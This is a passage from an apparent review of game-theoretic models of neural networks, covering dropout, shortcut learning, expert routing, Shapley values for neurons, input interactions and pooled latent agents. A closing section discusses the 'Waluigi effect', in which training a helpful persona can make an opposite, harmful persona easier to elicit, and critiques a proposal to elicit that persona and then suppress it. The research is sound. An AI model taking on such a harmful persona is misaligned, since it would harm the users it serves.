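- On a breast cancer dataset, accuracy was higher at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 than at p = 0.
- On student performance and wine quality, where the network predicts a number, the error rose more slowly with noise at p = 0.9, especially when they also added noise to the training targets.
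- On car evaluation, every value of p above 0 made the results worse, and on eye movements there was no clear improvement.

The baseline makes these results hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, a network with p = 0 does not learn at all, and p = 1 is ordinary training, which is not among the values tested. If the definition is right, the comparisons are with an untrained network, and training made the network worse on car evaluation. If p was instead the probability of dropping a gradient, little learning took place at p = 0.9. An error that barely rises with noise would then be unsurprising, because a network whose output does not depend on its inputs is unaffected by noise in them. No experiment tested whether neurons had learned reusable parts, for example by giving a network familiar properties in new combinations.

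### Training examples as players

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also model shortcuts as a game, but their players are the training examples. Each example pushes on the network's weights, and they assume that this push strengthens either the part of the network that detects the core feature, which always agrees with the correct answer, or a separate part that detects a shortcut. An example's payoff depends on how well its push agrees with the combined update from all the examples, so its payoff is highest when it pushes the same way as the majority.

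This is closer to a stag hunt than to a public-goods game, because either feature can sustain itself once enough examples support it. Evolutionary game theorists study which of the two states survives as players' random switches become ever rarer. Li and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on the full dataset favors the shortcut, while updates from small batches favor the core feature.

Li and colleagues trained networks on colored digits from two classes. The networks learned color quickly and shape later. Smaller batches reduced their reliance on color, while noise in the images increased it. The payoffs here come from gradients, which one can compute. But Li and colleagues assume that the network has two separate parts and that examples switch between them by a given rule, so the theorems show what follows from these assumptions, not that ordinary networks satisfy them.

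### Routing tokens to experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. If most tokens go to the same experts, the others stay idle. Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, models this as a congestion game in which tokens are the drivers and experts are the roads. Expert i has quality qi and receives a share μi of the tokens. Congestion lowers its value to γ · μi less than its quality, and a further term, with strength λ, rewards spreading tokens widely. The equilibrium satisfies

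μi ∝ exp((qi − γ · μi)/λ)

The game has a strictly convex potential, so this equilibrium exists and is unique. For two experts with qualities 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the better one receives 73% of the tokens without congestion and about 62% when γ = 2.

Without the congestion term, the formula is the softmax function that routers use. On OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts in each such layer, the game predicted the experts' loads with an error of 0.199, compared with 0.200 for softmax with a fitted temperature. Dividing the tokens into four types improved the game's predictions, but using a separate softmax function for each type did better still. Mouzouni states that the game is not a better predictor than softmax.

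He uses it instead to follow training. The value of γ that best fits the loads rose from about 14 early in training to between 36 and 39, then fell to 8.5. He interprets this as a router that first learns to spread the load and later sends tokens to the experts that suit them best. A second model, OpenMoE-8B, showed a similar rise and a smaller fall. The estimates of quality come from the router's own scores, so the game redescribes the router's behavior at any one time. The change over training is more informative, and it held when he estimated quality in three other ways.

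Congestion is an externality, because a token that goes to a busy expert takes up capacity that other tokens could use. *PMR* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert a price that rises when its load is too high and falls when it is too low. The router subtracts a function of this price from its score for that expert. The full method, which also changes how the router matches tokens to experts, improved average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.45 to 2.65 percentage points. It involves no players or equilibrium, so one can price an externality without analyzing a game.

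*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi, 2026) models the experts as players with private payoffs. Each expert chooses a position in a space of prompt characteristics, and its influence on a prompt declines with distance. Its share of the training on that prompt is its influence divided by the total influence of all experts. Its payoff is its average share, so one expert can gain only if another loses.

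The game predicts when experts will specialize. If influence declines along a bell curve of width σ, prompts vary along one dimension with variance v, and N experts all start at the center, they separate when

σ² < v · (N − 2)/(N − 1)

With seven experts and a variance of 1, this happens when σ is below about 0.91. Two experts never separate, whatever the width.

Lovett and colleagues trained seven experts as LoRA additions to a model with 1.5 billion weights, using prompts from seven safety benchmarks. In their sharpest setting, the expert with the largest share of a new prompt also had the lowest loss on it about 90% of the time, compared with 15% when they shuffled the shares among prompts. They also traced harmful answers to one expert, and retraining only that expert reduced the success rate of attacks on a safety test from 51% to 2%.

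The payoffs in this game determine what each expert learns, but an expert receives its share whether or not it learns anything from the data. Under any sensible division of the data, an expert trained mostly on one kind of prompt should be best at that kind. So the 90% figure shows that the division predicts the experts' skills, which is useful, but it doesn't show that an equilibrium divides the data better than ordinary clustering would.

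## Coalitions in place of equilibria: Shapley values and pooled agents

A Nash equilibrium depends on what each player could gain by changing its own action alone. Cooperative game theory instead assigns a value to every possible coalition of players. Researchers use these values to determine how much of the total each player should receive, or which players gain by joining a coalition. No player has to be at a best response, so this analysis applies to any trained network, whether or not its training reached an equilibrium.

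### Sharing credit between units

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule for sharing credit in 1953. Let V(S) be the performance of a network in which only the units in the set S are working. Switch the units on one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes the performance. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n units, this equals

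φi = (1/n) · ΣS [V(S and i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets that leave out unit i, |S| is the number of units in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size.

Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.5 with neither of two units, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. Whichever unit is added first raises accuracy by 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. The two values add up to the total improvement of 0.4, but removing either unit alone doesn't reduce accuracy. If there were ten duplicates, each would have a value of only 0.04, however important the feature they share.

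Now suppose that accuracy stays at 0.5 unless both units are working. Whichever unit is added second raises accuracy by 0.4, so each Shapley value is again 0.2, although removing either unit now lowers accuracy by the full 0.4. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish duplicates from units that work only as a pair, but an equilibrium analysis can. If each unit chooses whether to switch on and its payoff is the network's accuracy, having both units off is an equilibrium only when they work only as a pair.

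Shapley values can differ between equilibria with the same loss. The following examples are independent calculations for the linear autoencoder with input variances of 4, 2 and 1, where V is the negative of the loss. If one hidden unit responds to x1 and the other to x2, their Shapley values are 4 and 2. If they respond to x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, each has a value of 3. The network computes the same function in both cases. The values describe how much each unit contributes to reducing the loss at the equilibrium that training reached, but they don't explain why training reached it.

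### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) computed these values for image networks. The players were filters, the units of a convolutional network. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, without retraining the network.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a network's performance among its filters that meets three conditions. A filter that never changes the performance gets zero, and two interchangeable filters get equal values. If the performance measure is a sum of parts, a filter's value is the sum of its values for each part. Hospitals that can't share patient data could therefore each compute the values on their own data and add the results.

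Inception-v3, one of the two networks, has 17,216 filters, too many to test every subset. Ghorbani and Zou instead remove filters one by one in random orders. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they stop and count all further changes in that order as zero. They also keep a range of plausible values for each filter, and continue sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On the smaller SqueezeNet, this selective sampling gave nearly the same values as plain sampling, with fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters instead of about 100,000. Stopping early reduced the computation by almost another factor of ten.

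The values were concentrated in a few filters. Removing the top 10 reduced Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Important filters in early layers responded to simple properties such as vertical stripes, while those in later layers responded to properties such as how crowded a scene was.

Measuring performance by the recognition rate for one class identified filters specific to that class. For zebras, one filter responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to the object's shape and another to people with visible arms, probably because dumbbells and arms often appear together in photographs.

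Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with neuron conductance, which estimates importance from gradients.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed before ImageNet accuracy fell to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after removing harmful filters | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after removing filters that attacks exploit | 67% | 53.2% |

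The third test used a SqueezeNet trained to classify gender, which was initially 84.9% accurate. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised its accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. The same benchmark was used to choose the filters and measure the improvement, so part of the gain may not carry over to other faces.

The fourth test used an attack that makes tiny changes to images. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Ghorbani and Zou caution that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still fool the network.

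These results show which filters a finished network relies on, but a network that could adapt after losing a filter might recover its feature in other filters. Ghorbani and Zou also trained a SqueezeNet with dropout, which they expected to make filters more redundant. The filters' Shapley values moved closer to zero, and the network tolerated the removal of almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable. But removing the 30 most valuable filters still destroyed its performance.

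### Selecting neurons during training

*Game Theory Meets Statistical Mechanics in Deep Learning Design* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2024) describes NEUROGAME, a method that uses Shapley values to decide which neurons can pass signals to the next layer. It divides each layer into small groups of neighboring neurons and keeps the groups with the highest payoffs. It then computes Shapley values within those groups and drops neurons whose values fall below a threshold.

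The payoff depends on activity, not accuracy. With the settings used in the experiments, a group's energy is the sum of 1/(ap · aq) over neighboring neurons p and q, where ap and aq are their activities, and lower energy gives a higher payoff. A neuron can therefore get a high payoff by being strongly active next to other active neurons, whether or not this helps the network classify the image.

The formula also conflicts with the aim that neurons should gain by cooperating. If all activities are positive, adding a neuron to a group adds positive terms to the energy and so lowers the payoff. Every Shapley value is then negative. The threshold is the first quartile of the values multiplied by a factor that keeps growing during training. With negative values, the threshold keeps falling, and if the values settle down, every neuron eventually passes. (This is an independent check of the printed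 formulas.)

NEUROGAME classified gender with 88.26% accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, compared with 80.19% for a fully connected network. But only NEUROGAME had a convolutional layer, which usually helps with images. Ghorbani and Zou reported 98.0% on the same dataset for an ordinary SqueezeNet.

On a dataset of faces from 14 age groups, NEUROGAME had higher precision for age than a convolutional network in nine groups and lower precision in five. For ages 90 to 99, its precision was 55.47%, against 36.50% for the convolutional network, but for ages 0 to 2 it was 69.96% against 85.60%. Showing that Shapley values cause these differences would require keeping the rest of the design and dropping the same number of neurons at random or by their activity alone.

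### When the players are inputs

Another line of research treats parts of the input as players, such as patches of an image or words in a prompt. V(S) is now the network's output when only the inputs in S are visible and baseline values replace the others. The Harsanyi dividend measures what a set of inputs contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. *INTER* (2025), which uses it to reduce hallucination in models that describe images, gives the formula as

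I(A) = ΣB (−1)^(|A| − |B|) · V(B)

where B runs over all subsets of A. For two players, this is V(both) − V(first) − V(second) + V(neither). With the accuracies from the two-unit examples, the pair's dividend is −0.4 for the duplicates and +0.4 for the units that need each other. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the set's members, which is why it could not separate the two cases.

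In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University proposes treating sets with large dividends as concepts a network has learned. A concept for a face, for example, would contribute to the output only when all the relevant patches are visible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) sets out to prove that well-trained networks usually have only a few large dividends for each input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports the same pattern for images, text and three-dimensional objects.

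The dividends of any function reproduce its output for every way of masking the input, because there are as many dividends as ways of masking. Proponents also stress this property for neural networks, but the informative property is the sparsity of the dividends, which depends on several choices by the researchers. In the 2026 experiments on images, the players were the ten blocks with the highest average activity, and in those on text, researchers selected meaningful phrases by hand. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that a revised method finds sparser interactions than the original, and that more of them recur in other networks.

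The dividends also depend on the baseline. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs that both equal 1. With a baseline of 0, the pair has a dividend of 1 and each input alone has 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the pair and each single input have dividends of 0.25, so the same network now appears to have three concepts instead of one. (This example is not from the cited papers.) *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that no theory guarantees that such interactions match human concepts. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the interaction between two inputs can change with the number of other inputs visible, so a single average can hide this variation.

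These dividends depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, so they are the same for every mixture the autoencoder's hidden units can use, and they can't show which feature an individual unit learned.

### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when several agents inside one model all benefit from acting as a group. They define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so it prefers the outcomes it considers likely.

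The agents combine by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P1(o)^β1 · P2(o)^β2 · … / Z

The weights β are nonnegative and add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as taking the β-weighted average of the agents' utilities and applying a softmax. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

Suppose two agents with equal weights choose the first word of a greeting.

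| Word | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.912 |
| Ahoy | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| Howdy | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.044 |

For "ahoy", the pool multiplies the square roots of 0.16 and 0.01, which gives 0.04, and divides by Z = 0.91. Agent 1's average utility is −0.494 alone and −0.453 in the group, so it gains 0.041, and by symmetry agent 2 gains the same. Each agent makes the other's second choice unlikely, which leaves more probability for the word they both prefer. But if the agents' probabilities were 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, each would lose about 0.006.

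Lee and colleagues chose this utility because language models learn by maximizing the log probability of text that people wrote. Here, though, the agents score outcomes that the group itself would produce, so a gain from joining does not necessarily mean better predictions.

Nor is the group at a Nash equilibrium if the agents can choose which probabilities to submit. If agent 1 submitted 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its average utility by its original probabilities would rise further, to −0.389. (The numerical examples of pooling are independent calculations.)

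### When everyone can gain

Lee and colleagues prove that when there are three or more possible outcomes, for any number of agents, some distributions allow all of them to gain. This holds for any choice of weights unless one agent has all the weight. If a group's distribution can arise from agents who all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it.

With only two outcomes, two different agents can never both gain, because the pooled probability always lies between theirs. If both agents prefer the same outcome and give it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it about 0.79. This is higher than the first agent's probability, so the first agent gains, but lower than the second's, so the second loses. If the agents prefer different outcomes, both lose.

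Under linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, the agents can never all gain. In the greeting example, it gives "ahoy" and "howdy" probabilities of 0.085 each, and both agents lose about 0.21. Averaging different distributions spreads probability more widely, so outcomes to which each agent assigns low probability occur more often.

Even with logarithmic pooling, some sets of agents can't all gain, whatever their weights. Suppose each of three agents gives a different word a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. An agent gains only if the group gives its preferred word more than 0.8, and two words can't both have a probability above 0.8. Agents that are almost copies of the group's distribution generally can't all gain either.

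When an agent is a group of smaller agents, it can gain without all of them gaining. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person whose goals fit those of a productive team, but whose desire to sleep does not.

### Suppressing an unwanted persona

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to behave well can make the opposite behavior easier to elicit. They call the helpful persona Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after two video game characters. Each persona is one of the pooled distributions. Its profile is the logarithm of its probabilities, shifted so that the average under the group's distribution is zero. For small changes in the weights,

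change in log P(o) ≈ Σi (change in βi) · vi(o)

where vi is persona i's profile.

Suppose Luigi's profile has a length of 2, and its weight rises by 0.1. This alone would change the model's log-probabilities by 0.2. If the total change during training is limited to 0.05, changes in the other personas' weights must offset at least 0.15. If Waluigi's profile is exactly opposite and the only other persona has no preferences, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.075.

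The paper's general inequality also allows personas similar to Luigi to lose weight, so weight could move from one helpful persona to another without any increase for Waluigi. The paper states a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposing persona and no other persona loses weight. That case is impossible within the limit because the weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and no other persona loses any, Waluigi must lose some. The theorem therefore doesn't show that strengthening a helpful persona always strengthens its opposite.

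The second result is about how best to reduce the probability of harmful outcomes. If training can only reweight existing personas, the possible reduction depends on how well combinations of their profiles separate harmful outcomes from harmless ones. Eliciting a Waluigi persona first can add a new profile to these combinations, and training can then push the model away from that persona.

For example, suppose the probability of a harmful outcome is 20% and the total change in log-probabilities can be at most 0.1. The probability falls to about 17.6% if the existing profiles can make only 60% of the ideal correction, and to 16% if the new profile supplies the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that eliciting Waluigi and then suppressing it works better than only strengthening Luigi.

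The advantage requires a profile that the existing ones can't reproduce and whose new part is correlated with harmful outcomes. In the greeting example, two independent profiles already cover every possible change among three words, so a third adds nothing. A language model has many more possible outputs, which leaves more room for new profiles. But the comparison leaves out how creating the harmful persona changes the model, and that change could make the model more dangerous if the suppression fails. Ordinary training can also do more than reweight fixed personas, so it may be able to find the missing direction without Waluigi.

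### Looking for the agents in a real network

Lee and colleagues describe the personas as names for components of the probability model, which need not correspond to anything people can recognize or to any particular circuit. They do not claim to have found these distributions in a trained model.

Lee and colleagues show that any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of different agents, so finding one set of components would prove little. The pool in the greeting example could also come from one agent that says "hello" 99.5% of the time and another with no preference. Requiring every agent to gain excludes that pair, since the first agent loses, but it still allows many others. For example, both of the original agents would still gain after small changes that cancel out in the pool.

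Following the same personas across many prompts would give better evidence. Researchers could estimate a small set of personas from one group of prompts, fix how each responds to context, and test whether changing only their weights predicts the model's probabilities on new prompts. The personas should predict better than arbitrary sets of the same size and reappear when researchers retrain the model from other random seeds.

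An intervention would be more convincing. If some internal activity controls the weight of one persona, strengthening that activity should change the probabilities of all words in the pattern that the persona's profile predicts. To test the advice about Waluigi, researchers could compare suppressing the persona directly with eliciting it before suppressing it, using the same total amount of training for both methods and counting the elicitation step toward that total.
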